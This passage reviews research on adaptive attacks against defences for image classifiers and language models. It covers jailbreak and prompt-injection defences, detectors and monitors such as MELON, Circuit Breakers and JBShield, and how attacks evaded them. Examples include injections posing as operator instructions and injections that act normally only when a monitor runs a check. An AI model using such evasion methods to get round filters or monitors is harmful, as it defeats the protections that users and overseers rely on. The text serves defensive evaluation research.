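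A defence based on error-correcting codes still had nearly 40% accuracy when every pixel could move by half its range, which is enough to turn any picture grey. Its designers presented the same results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell quickly as the allowed change grew. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) traced the inflated accuracy to the defence's implementation, which squeezed each score into the range from 0 to 1 and then took logarithms repeatedly, making the gradients numerically unstable. When the team removed those steps and attacked the underlying scores with a better loss, accuracy fell from the reported 57% to below 20%, and repeated attempts at each wrong label took it below 5%.

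The absence of warning signs in an evaluation is only weak evidence that a defence works. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning signs in the evaluation of a detector called The Odds are Odd, partly because its designers had published little beyond detection rates, but the detector still failed.

### Thirteen more defences

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive attack by their own designers, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. To find out whether this better testing had produced stronger defences, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen from three leading conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and weakened or broke all of them.

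Seven of the thirteen defences allow a direct comparison of accuracy before and after. The pixel limit was 0.01 for ensemble diversity and about 0.031 for the other six.

| Defence | Idea | Accuracy under earlier attacks | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Each layer passes on only its largest values | 13.1%; 50.0% with adversarial training | 0%; 0.16% |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss | Training pulls each class towards its own fixed point | 24% | Under 0.5% |
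| Error-correcting codes | Many yes-or-no classifiers spell out a code for each class | 57% | Under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Several models learn to differ in their second choices | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | The model averages over blends with other pictures | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net | The program drops pixels at random and reconstructs them | 35%; 50% with adversarial training | 15%; 32% |
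| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Each class has its own detector | 30% or 55%, depending on the version | 11% or 37% |

The other six defences have to be measured differently. A defence for speech recognition, for example, raised the typical change needed to fool the system from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536. Two detectors ended up catching none of the attacks.

Some of the failures again came from gradient masking. In k-Winners-Take-All the masking was intentional, meant to make gradients useless. A tiny change to the input alters which values survive in each layer, so the output jumps and the gradient at any one point describes only a tiny region around it. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the current image.

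Ensemble diversity had no masking. Its designers had run several attacks, but the main ones were close variants of each other and took only ten steps. Stronger attacks broke the defence, mostly without requiring any insight into how it worked. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Accuracy then fell to 20% with 50 steps, 10% with 250 steps, and 7% with three attempts per picture. A different kind of attack, which starts from a badly distorted picture and works back towards the original, cut it to 5%, and repeating that attack cut it to zero.

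Attacks also failed because they were designed for the wrong goal. The Odds are Odd adds noise to a picture and checks whether the classifier's scores change suspiciously. This makes standard attacks easy to catch, because they produce pictures that the classifier labels with unusually high or very low confidence. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary picture of another class and searched for a small change to the target picture that would give it the same scores. The simpler version of the detector caught 17% of the resulting pictures. When the team also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, although it still rejected some unaltered pictures. Its designers had reported a detection rate of 71.4%.

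Tramèr and colleagues expected asymmetrical adversarial training to survive their attacks because it looked so careful. To get past its simpler version, an altered picture must fool the main classifier and then satisfy the detector for the class the classifier chose. The designers tested the defence with an attack that raised the scores of all the wrong classes' detectors together, which wasted most of the allowed change to the picture. Tramèr and colleagues targeted one wrong class at a time. They call a loss "consistent" if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and even a perfect optimiser may fail if the loss is inconsistent.

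Masking can also make adversarial training less effective. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training reached 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone. ME-Net fell to 32%, while the same network with adversarial training alone keeps over 40%. In adversarial training, a model learns to resist the examples the training attack finds, so it learns little when the defence has already severely weakened that attack.

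All thirteen defences failed, but the team had picked them to illustrate different ideas and not at random, so the result doesn't estimate how often defences fail in general. The team did not choose them for their results, however, and the designers of twelve confirmed the findings. The team used only well-known techniques, whereas Athalye and colleagues had needed to develop new ones in 2018. By 2020, testers had the techniques they needed but were copying adaptive attacks from earlier papers without fitting them to the new defence.

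### AutoAttack and RobustBench

One remedy is to not let the people who built a defence choose the attacks used to test it. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, the standard tool described earlier, to do this by running four attacks with fixed settings.

Two of the four are versions of PGD that set their own step size. They begin with steps of twice the pixel limit and check their progress at intervals. If fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the search has stalled, they halve the step and restart from the best point so far. The two differ in their loss, and one uses cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which can mask gradients when a model is very confident. Suppose a classifier gives its top three classes scores of 10, 4 and 2. It assigns the first a probability of 99.7%, and the gradient shrinks in proportion to the remaining 0.3%. Multiplying every score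 by 100 changes none of the classifier's decisions, but it reduces that remainder to about 10^−261, which a computer normally rounds to zero.

The other version uses a loss that ignores the scale of the scores:

DLR = −(score of the right class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

The example gives −6/8, or −0.75, both before and after the multiplication. A positive value means the classifier has misclassified the picture. The cross-entropy version of the attack left one defence at 89% accuracy, while the DLR version, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn, reduced it to zero.

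The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error instead of the worst change within the limit. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search with 5,000 queries per picture. It uses the model's scores but not its gradients, so masking the gradients does not block it directly. It cut the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All to 20%, compared with 32% for the better version of PGD and 79% for FAB.

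Testing defences with the same attack makes their published claims comparable. In 2020, Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to test two defences whose designers had reported 66.9% and 68.7% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, far above the 47% reported for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. The two defences fell to 27% and 36%, below the older adversarial training, which fell only to 44%. The best CIFAR-10 model in the study scored 59.5% under AutoAttack and 89.7% on unaltered pictures.

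*RobustBench* (2020) turned this into a public leaderboard, which grew to more than 120 models. It restricts which models may enter, to keep out defences that merely obstruct gradients. The organisers also invite adaptive attacks from outsiders, because designers might otherwise adapt their defences to AutoAttack.

That danger has no technical fix. Tramèr and colleagues offer an informal rule that for any attack, someone can build a non-robust defence that stops it. AutoAttack had already been run on four of the thirteen defences they studied. On two of those it only partly succeeded, while their hand-built attacks broke the defence completely. For example, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of k-Winners-Take-All to 18.5%, and their attack reduced it to 0.16%. AutoAttack also can't be applied directly to many detectors, because it doesn't account for defences that reject inputs. Croce and Hein,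 who created AutoAttack, propose it as a minimum test for new defences.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) raises the opposite objection, that AutoAttack is unrealistically strong. At the leaderboard's usual pixel limit of 8/255, it alters pictures so much that simple detectors catch nearly all of them. This is a fair criticism of AutoAttack's realism, but weaker evidence that the detectors are useful, because AutoAttack doesn't try to evade them. An attacker who knew about a detector would try to, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

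### Can an AI agent break a defence?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool could replace people in designing adaptive attacks. They had in mind fixed procedures like AutoAttack, not AI agents that can read a defence's code and write a new attack for it.

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to measure how well AI agents can break image defences. They searched more than 600,000 papers and kept 211 that clearly proposed image defences, had public code and differed enough from each other. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours' work, which left 51 working implementations from 46 papers. The team added 24 tidy versions of known defences from a self-study course. The agent gets each defence's code and 1,000 images, and breaks the defence if it brings accuracy below half the normal level.

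The agent worked in four stages, and the counts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model of early 2025, show where it got stuck on the 51 research defences:

| Stage | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Obtain usable gradients | 22 |
| Make a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Make a many-step attack work | 11 |

The newer model broke 21% of the research defences and 54% of the course exercises. The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke more of the exercises (75%) but fewer of the research defences (13% by the paper's main count, 17% by another). Much of the difficulty was ordinary software trouble. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an obsolete version of the programming library TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version. The agents also failed to overcome gradient masking. When an agent had gradients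 that were no use for an attack, it never found the right fix.

These results are a poor guide to what a current agent could do, because they are more than a year old and coding agents have improved a great deal since. In the 2026 *Claudini* experiments, described above, a later agent improved on published attack algorithms, but the researchers supplied a loss and the models had usable gradients. Most of the attacks in this section required noticing that a gradient was misleading and working out why, which is a separate skill.

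### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no change to a particular input within a given distance can alter the model's answer. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, while the share of test inputs with both a correct answer and a certificate gives a lower bound.

A proof and an attack can set close lower and upper bounds on a model's robust accuracy. One classifier of handwritten digits in Croce and Hein's study had a proven robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 93.96%. The true figure must lie between the two, so on a test set of 10,000 digits, a stronger attack could fool the classifier on at most 64 more images. This classifier also held up best under attack of the digit classifiers in the study.

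Randomised smoothing is a way of obtaining certificates for large networks. It adds random noise to many copies of a picture, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the most common class has probability pA and the runner-up has pB, the answer cannot change within a radius of

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability of a value below a given point, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The formula comes from the worst case, in which moving the picture a distance r lowers the first probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and raises the second to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The answer cannot change while the first value is above the second, so setting them equal and solving for r gives R. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the inverse values are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about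 0.64, the distance at which both probabilities could be one half.

The radius is the straight-line distance between two pictures, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. If all of them change equally, a radius of 0.64 allows each to change by about 0.012. The usual attack limit allows each to change by 0.031, which gives a distance of up to 1.74, so this certificate does not cover most of that range.

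A larger σ increases the radius if the probabilities stay the same, but they usually don't, because heavier noise makes the picture harder to recognise. Sampling also takes much more computation than an ordinary classifier, which runs once per picture. The tester doesn't know the network's true probabilities and has to estimate pA cautiously from a finite number of copies. If every copy gets the same label and the tester wants 99.9% confidence, a thousand copies with σ = 0.5 certify a radius of about 1.2, and a hundred thousand copies only raise it to about 1.9.

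In 2019, Carlini and colleagues judged that defences without proofs did better than provable ones. Croce and Hein found the same a year later, when they compared provable defences with adversarial training for large changes to pictures like those in CIFAR-10. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) concludes that no defence yet satisfactorily combines scalability, provable guarantees and practical robustness.

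A certificate also covers only the changes it describes. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, cites the "Shadow Attack" as one that broke certified defences. If the proof is correct, such an attack must change the picture by more than the certified distance. A person may still see no important difference between two pictures that are far apart by this measure, such as a photograph and a slightly brighter copy.

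This problem is much worse for language, because text has no convenient limit on what an attacker may change. A certificate that a model's answer survives the replacement of any three words would not cover a jailbreak that rewrites the whole request. Smoothing can add noise to the numbers that represent each token inside a model, but a certificate for small shifts in those numbers does not cover swapped tokens or an added paragraph. An image certificate also guarantees only that a label stays the same, while a chatbot can refuse or comply in many different wordings, so a proof for a chatbot would need an exact definition of a harmful answer.

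## Adaptive attacks on language-model defences

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to test twelve published language-model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, much as Athalye, Tramèr and others had earlier tested defences for image classifiers. Against most of the twelve, the attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time. Most of the designers had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

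Existing kinds of attack were enough. For each defence, the team chose whichever of the methods described earlier seemed most likely to work: GCG, reinforcement learning, the genetic search guided by a language model, or human attackers.

### Twelve defences in four classes

Three of the defences change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks untrusted material, such as a tool's output, with special characters so that the model can tell it apart from the user's instructions and ignore any commands in it. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material so that the model still follows that request. RPO searches for text that the developer can add to the prompt to make the model refuse known attacks.

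Another three defences train the model on examples of attacks. Circuit Breakers targets jailbreaks, while StruQ and MetaSecAlign target prompt injections. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are filters, which are separate models that label text as safe or unsafe. Data Sentinel and MELON use a hidden test to look for injections, and the attacker supposedly doesn't know its details.

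The team followed each defence's original evaluation, so the benchmarks differ between defences. HarmBench is a list of harmful requests. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that uses tools such as email and a calendar, and hides a malicious task in the material the assistant reads while working for the user. The team used 80 of its scenarios. OpenPromptInject and Alpaca contain text tasks without tools.

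| Defence | Class | Benchmark | Attack | Adaptive attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | AgentDojo | Genetic search, people | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | AgentDojo | Genetic search, people | 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | HarmBench | Reinforcement learning; GCG | 98%; 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | HarmBench | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Alpaca | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
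| MetaSecAlign | Training | AgentDojo | Genetic search, people | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | AgentDojo | Genetic search, people | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | AgentDojo | Genetic search, people | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | AgentDojo | Genetic search, people | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | AgentDojo | Genetic search, people | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | OpenPromptInject | Reinforcement learning | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
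| MELON | Hidden test | AgentDojo | Genetic search, people | 76% without knowledge of the defence, 95% with it |

The AgentDojo rates come from the genetic search. The team ran the defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro, except for MELON, which it ran on Llama 3.3 70B, and MetaSecAlign, which is itself a model.

### Why the defences failed

Prompt Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's request, on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from it. The successful injections instead presented the malicious action as something the assistant had to do before it could complete the user's task, so the reminder did nothing to discourage that action.

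StruQ's designers trained it on attacks they had generated with fixed rules and some optimisation. The reinforcement-learning attacker usually got past it by making the injected text look like instructions from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues compare this with adversarial training on images, where training on fixed or weak attacks also failed to generalise. Only training against attacks optimised inside the training loop, as Mądry and colleagues did, has produced meaningful robustness for images.

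Protect AI's detector is a small classifier trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The injections that passed it read like routine office notes, such as a company policy about which files to delete. Whether such a note is malicious depends on what the user wants and who wrote it, which can't be determined from the wording alone. A stricter filter would catch more of them but also block more legitimate notes. The search also received the detector's confidence score after every attempt, which showed when an injection was becoming less suspicious to the detector.

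MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs take the same action, the instruction must have come from the tools' output, so MELON raises an alarm. The genetic search had no information about this design at first but still found injections that happened to work only in the normal run. Once the team gave it the MELON paper and code, it produced injections that told the assistant to act during the user's task but to do nothing suspicious when summarising. MELON's main advantage had been that attackers didn't know about the second run, and anyone who read the paper could write injections that evaded it.

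### Static and adaptive results on the same model

Nasr and colleagues also ran one of AgentDojo's static attacks against the same combinations of model and defence. This gives a fairer comparison than the designers' original figures.

| Defence | Static success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Median queries to first success, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive success, GPT-5 Mini | User tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
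|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 58% |

The paper reports that static attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching succeeded as little as 1% of the time. That figure matches the result for Spotlighting combined with MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist such attacks. Static attacks on MetaSecAlign alone succeeded only 5% of the time, though its designers had reported 2%. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the static success rate only from 30% to 28%, so it did little even against these weak attacks. The static test was badly misleading for PIGuard and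 MELON, which stopped every static attack on Gemini but failed against most of the adaptive ones.

The choice of model can also make a static test meaningless. GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack with no defence, so any defence added to it would have scored perfectly.

Adaptive attacks were less successful against GPT-5 Mini, and some defences seem to have helped. Spotlighting lowered the attack success rate from 75% to 47%. The paper's statement that prompting defences add no robustness fits the Gemini results well but fits these poorly. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would bring a high success rate against GPT-5 Mini too, but they ran the search only once per scenario, and its results vary a lot between runs.

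Some of the gap between static and adaptive rates may come from retrying rather than adaptation. The static attack was a single template, while the search could make up to 800 attempts on each scenario and needed only one success. A fairer control would send hundreds of varied static attacks to the same scenario. The distinction matters little for judging whether a defence is safe to rely on, since a real attacker can also retry.

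### The human competition

Human attackers in the competition described earlier, which had more than 500 participants, broke every defence they faced. They made 265 successful injections against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON. Even the strictest filter setting let 123 through. On the scenarios that both attempted, human attackers collectively had a success rate of 100%, compared with 69% for the genetic search.

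For each of five defences, the organisers picked one scenario and ran it on six models, with and without the defence. Contestants saw a made-up name for each model and did not know that a defence might be present. In 17 of the 30 comparisons, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the defence than without it. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it.

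A filter is unlikely to help attackers that much. These rates count every submission, and contestants who had found a working injection kept sending shorter versions of it to earn more points. The rates therefore depend heavily on how contestants used their attempts, so they are a poor measure of a defence's strength. MELON was the only defence that lowered the rate on nearly every model, in five of six cases. It reduced the rate from 11.1% to 0.4% on Gemini 2.5 Pro in reasoning mode.

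Nasr and colleagues advise companies to give human testers full details of the defences. This competition did not provide them, so its results may understate what informed attackers could achieve.

### Limits of the study

Nasr and colleagues warn that their numbers can't be compared across defences, because the benchmarks and the attackers' goals differ. The results therefore don't show that filters are better than training, even though PIGuard, a filter, failed on 71% of AgentDojo scenarios and Circuit Breakers, which relies on training, failed on 100% of HarmBench requests. The team also chose the attack for each defence by judgement and didn't run every attack on every defence, so other attacks might have succeeded more often against some defences.

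They also left out "plan-then-execute" designs such as CaMeL, in which the agent decides which actions to take before it reads any untrusted material, so an injection cannot add a new action. The team skipped these designs because the attack was certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They add that such designs suit only some tasks and make the agent less useful. The exclusion is reasonable for a study of how designers test their defences, but it means the twelve results don't support the claim that every known defence against prompt injection fails.

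### Is it enough to raise the attacker's cost?

Nasr and colleagues placed no tight limit on the computation their attacks could use. A critic could object that locks and alarms also fail against a determined burglar and are still worth having. Many attackers are casual, and a defence that makes an attack take ten times as much effort will deter some of them. The team accepts part of this argument, describing filters as a limited component that is still useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

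They reply that they were asking whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. A defence can still rely on the amount of computation an attack needs, as encryption does, but that amount has to exceed what existing technology can deliver.

The query counts weaken the argument that these particular defences help by making attacks take more effort. On Gemini, the median number of queries to a first success rose from 13 with no defence to 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they somewhat understate the number of queries needed, especially for PIGuard. Still, 46 automated queries would deter very few attackers, and PIGuard also cut the share of user tasks completed from 74% to 39%. With no defence, switching from Gemini to GPT-5 Mini raised the median from 13 to 58.

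### Later comparisons

Later tests showed similar gaps, but not all of them came from adaptation. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) proposed the Sanitizer, a defence in which a language model rewrites everything an agent's tools return and removes whatever looks like an injected instruction. The Sanitizer cut the success rate of AgentDojo's own attacks on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 58% to 0%.

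They suspected the benchmark was too easy, so they built a harder test in three stages. Each later stage attacked only the cases where the previous one had failed. The first used an existing AgentDojo attack. The second used seven new templates that disguised the injection as trusted data, sometimes beside an obviously malicious decoy. In the third, a language model with information about the defence revised its injections over ten rounds, using feedback from the defence.

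On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, the total attack success rate against the Sanitizer rose from 0% in the first stage to 30%. Against PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and delete injections, it rose from 8% to 75.5%. New static templates accounted for 64 percentage points of that increase, and the adaptive attacker added only 3.5.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that getting past the Sanitizer takes a much more capable attacker. The Sanitizer clearly did better than PromptArmor in the same test, but the new templates already accounted for 12.5 percentage points of the 30% attack success rate against it. Ten rounds is also a small budget, so a persistent attacker may be able to succeed much more than 30% of the time.

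Tests of web agents, which click and type on websites for a user, show the same weakness of old static attacks. For *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) made pop-ups that look like ordinary requests to sign in, prove that the user is human or allow notifications. The button leads to a malicious page or download, whose address appears in the original page's code but not on the screen. The team first tested each defence with fixed pop-ups. Then a language model that knew how the defence worked rewrote the pop-ups in up to ten rounds, and the team ran each selected page three more times.

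The tests covered agents that see only screenshots and agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. The adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time against both kinds of agent, on average across the defences. The fixed pop-ups had already succeeded 78% of the time on average against the screenshot-only agents and 81% against the others, because most defences hardly reduced the success rate. Several of the same defences had brought the success rate close to zero on an older benchmark that used pop-ups with an openly stated malicious purpose.

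Adapting the attacks made a large difference against only a few defences. Against SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots for signs of an injection, the fixed attacks had a 16% success rate on the agents with page lists, while the adaptive attacks reached 81%. SnapGuard's success against the fixed attacks was partly luck, because plain borders in the screenshots triggered its check for overly simple images. All the attacks were developed on one fairly small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, although many also worked unchanged on two other models.

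Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, found a much larger effect of adaptation on jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activations, gradients or output probabilities. They set each detector's threshold to raise false alarms on 5% of harmless prompts. The attacker then ran GCG with a combined loss:

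L = (1 − λ) × L(jailbreak) + λ × L(evasion)

The first term rewards a compliant answer, and the second rewards making the targeted detector classify the prompt as harmless. The weight λ, which was 0.05 or 0.1 in these attacks, balances the two.

| Detector | Share of GCG jailbreaks detected in a separate test | Share of adaptive jailbreaks detected, Llama 2 | Share of adaptive jailbreaks detected, Vicuna |
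|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |

The separate test apparently used ordinary GCG without the evasion term. If so, a small change to the loss removed most of the detectors' ability to catch attacks. HiddenDetect, for instance, checks whether the model's activations point in a direction associated with refusal. An attacker can compute the same quantity and minimise it without preventing the model from producing a harmful answer.

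### What makes an attack adaptive enough

An attack can target a particular defence and still be weak. JBShield's designers tested it, another detector that reads activations, with an adaptive attack that never succeeded. Derya and Sunar (2026) built several attacks on the detector in *Revisiting JBShield* and found that success depended heavily on what each attack optimised.

JBShield computes two scores for each prompt. The toxic score measures how far the model's activations resemble those for harmful requests, and the jailbreak score measures how far they resemble those for known jailbreaks. It flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds:

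flag if s(toxic) ≥ T(toxic) and s(jailbreak) ≥ T(jailbreak)

An attacker therefore needs to lower only one score, but must also get the model to answer. Derya and Sunar tried the following objectives on 100 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B. They report success as a share of the requests for which the search produced a suffix. The last column instead gives success as a share of all 100 requests.

| What the attack tried to lower | Requests with a suffix | Reported success rate | Successes per 100 requests |
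|---|---|---|---|
| The model's tendency to refuse | 98 | 6.1% | 6 |
| The jailbreak score | 100 | 0% | 0 |
| Both scores, weighted equally | 98 | 14.2% | 14 |
| The toxic score | 94 | 50.0% | 47 |
| The tendency to refuse and the toxic score | 88 | 53.4% | 47 |

Lowering both scores at once, which seems like the obvious adaptive attack, did badly because changes that lowered one score tended to raise the other. A designer who tried only this attack could have reported an adaptive success rate of 14%. Lowering the jailbreak score alone was easy, but the model never gave a harmful answer. Derya and Sunar present the combined objective in the last row as their best attack, but over all requests it did no better than lowering the toxic score alone.

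They could not establish why the designers' attack had failed, because the JBShield paper doesn't give the attack's exact loss function and the designers hadn't released code for it. Recalibrating JBShield with different numbers of example prompts didn't fix the weakness, and the combined attack still succeeded 44% to 64% of the time.

An attack also needs enough queries to finish. The genetic search against AgentDojo mostly levelled off after 100 to 200 queries, so a tester who stopped it at ten would often have overestimated the defence's robustness. Knowledge of the defence also helps, but how much varies. Knowing about MELON's hidden test raised the search's success rate by 19 percentage points, though the search succeeded in most scenarios without that knowledge.

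No checklist can establish that an attack was adaptive enough, because a stronger attack may always exist. A tester can show that attacks with several different objectives failed, that more computation stopped helping, and that people who knew the defence's design also tried to break it. Nasr and colleagues recommend that designers spend time attacking their own defence by hand and release it in a form that others can easily attack. They also warn against treating any published attack, including their own, as a target for defences to beat.

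### Revised defences and the next attack

Once an attack breaks a defence, researchers can revise the defence, but the revised version needs to be tested with a new adaptive attack. Derya and Sunar went through this cycle within one paper. Their attack on JBShield left unusual traces in parts of the model that JBShield didn't examine, so they built a detector called Representation Trajectory Verification (RTV) to look for those traces.

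RTV first finds a "refusal direction" in the model's activations, which is the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts. It measures how closely the activations line up with this direction at three layers and at the last five tokens of the prompt. The resulting 15 numbers form a fingerprint f. RTV then computes the fingerprint's distance from the average fingerprint μ of ordinary prompts:

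d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)]

Σ describes how the 15 numbers usually vary and move together, so an unusual combination counts as far away even if each number looks normal on its own. RTV measures a prompt's distance from harmless prompts and from plain harmful requests, and flags the prompt if it is far from both. With the threshold set for 5% false alarms, RTV caught all 164 prompts designed to beat JBShield.

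Those prompts were a static attack on RTV, since their makers had optimised them against a different detector. Derya and Sunar therefore built two new attacks with full knowledge of RTV. The better one succeeded on 7% of requests and took 13 times as many steps as the attack on JBShield. They argue that RTV is hard to evade because the changes that stop the model from refusing also make the fingerprint look abnormal.

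The 7% is weaker evidence for the bind than it looks, though the bind may be real. Most of the searches used nearly all of their 600 steps, so longer searches might have succeeded more often. The team tried five weights for the evasion term on 20 requests and chose the smallest, so an even smaller one might have done better. As printed, the evasion term rewards fingerprints that are far from the harmless ones, which is the opposite of what the text describes. This may be only a misprint, but the code was not yet public.

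A revised defence can also become weaker against older attacks. RTV caught only 58% of jailbreaks made with PAIR, the 2023 method described earlier, while JBShield caught 77%. An attacker facing RTV would have little reason to use the resource-intensive new attack if PAIR often went undetected.

After testing existing detectors, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues introduced their own, MTK, which caught 76% of adaptive jailbreaks on Llama 2 and 85% on Vicuna. MTK tracks which known prompts lie nearest to a new prompt at each layer of the model. Rankings of neighbours change in jumps, so they have no useful gradient, and the attacker had to optimise a smooth substitute. The image defences that relied on rounding also lacked a useful gradient, and they looked robust until someone found a good enough substitute. MTK may hold up better, but outsiders would have to attack it to find out.

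Retraining a detector on the attack that broke it can make it flag harmless content too. In the web-agent study, Zhang and colleagues retrained the WARD detector on their own pop-ups, and the attack's success rate fell from around 90% to zero. But false alarms on similar, harmless pop-ups rose from about 1% to 39% for the screenshot agents and 77% for the other agents. The retrained detector had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. The reported success rates before retraining match those for the fixed pop-ups, so the zero rates probably don't come from a new adaptive attack on the retrained detector.

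Plan-then-execute designs are meant to avoid this cycle by limiting what an injection can influence instead of recognising each new one. In the figures that Bhagwatkar and colleagues collected for GPT-4o on AgentDojo, no attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but the agent completed 54% of its tasks when no attack was present, compared with 83% for an undefended agent. An attacker can still alter the information that an approved action uses, such as the contents of a summary, and a test that counts only unauthorised actions would miss this.

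## How successes are counted

The success rates in the previous section all depend on how the testers counted. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*, ran PAIR, the prompt-revising attack described earlier, on 60 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B. It succeeded on 19% of requests with 90 attempts each and on 33% with 512. A judge model had scored every response from 0 to 1, and these figures count only scores above 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the figures were 68% and 95%. (The 512-attempt version skipped PAIR's later rounds of revision, so a full search of that size might have done better.)

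The choice of judge matters about as much. The same paper tested an "inpainting" attack, which gives the opening of a compliant answer to a model that fills in gaps in text. The model then writes a prompt to precede it. The table shows the attack's success rate on 40 other requests, with 512 attempts at each. In the table, StrongREJECT and HarmBench are two widely used judge models.

| Target | StrongREJECT, threshold 0.5 | StrongREJECT, threshold 0.8 | HarmBench, threshold 0.8 |
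|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 100% | 53% | 90% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95% | 50% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B with Circuit Breakers | 85% | 25% | 50% |

The threshold also changes how useful the defence looks. Circuit Breakers lowers the attack's success rate on Llama 3 by about a tenth at a threshold of 0.5 and by half at 0.8.

A threshold also hides how harmful a response is. With a threshold of 0.5 and four attempts at a request, an attack whose responses all score 0.49 fails. An attack with one response at 0.51 and three at zero succeeds, and counts the same as an attack whose responses all score 0.99. While developing their own attack, Limbach and colleagues used a measure that averages over every threshold and number of attempts, which gives these three cases 0.49, 0.32 and 0.99.

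Results also vary with the set of requests. Jailbreak-R1, an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, was tested against a smaller Qwen model behind a filter and succeeded on 38% of the first 60 requests and 55% of the other 40. Limbach and colleagues think the second set was slightly easier, but with so few requests the 17-point gap could also be due to chance.

### Empty jailbreaks

The simplest automated judge searches a response for stock phrases of refusal and counts everything else as a success. Other judges are general-purpose language models given written grading instructions, or smaller models fine-tuned on examples that people have labelled. Any of these judges can produce a false positive, counting a response as a success when it gives the attacker nothing harmful.

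Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) argued in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that false positives explained many claims of near-perfect jailbreaks. One earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked 43% of the time against GPT-4. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The earlier paper's example seemed to show GPT-4 starting to explain how to make a bomb, but it had been cut short, and GPT-4's full responses contained nothing usable.

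Their StrongREJECT judge therefore grades how much a response would help the attacker. A language model decides whether the response is a refusal and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero. A response rated 3 for being specific and 4 for being convincing scores (0.5 + 0.75)/2, or 0.625, which counts as a success at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

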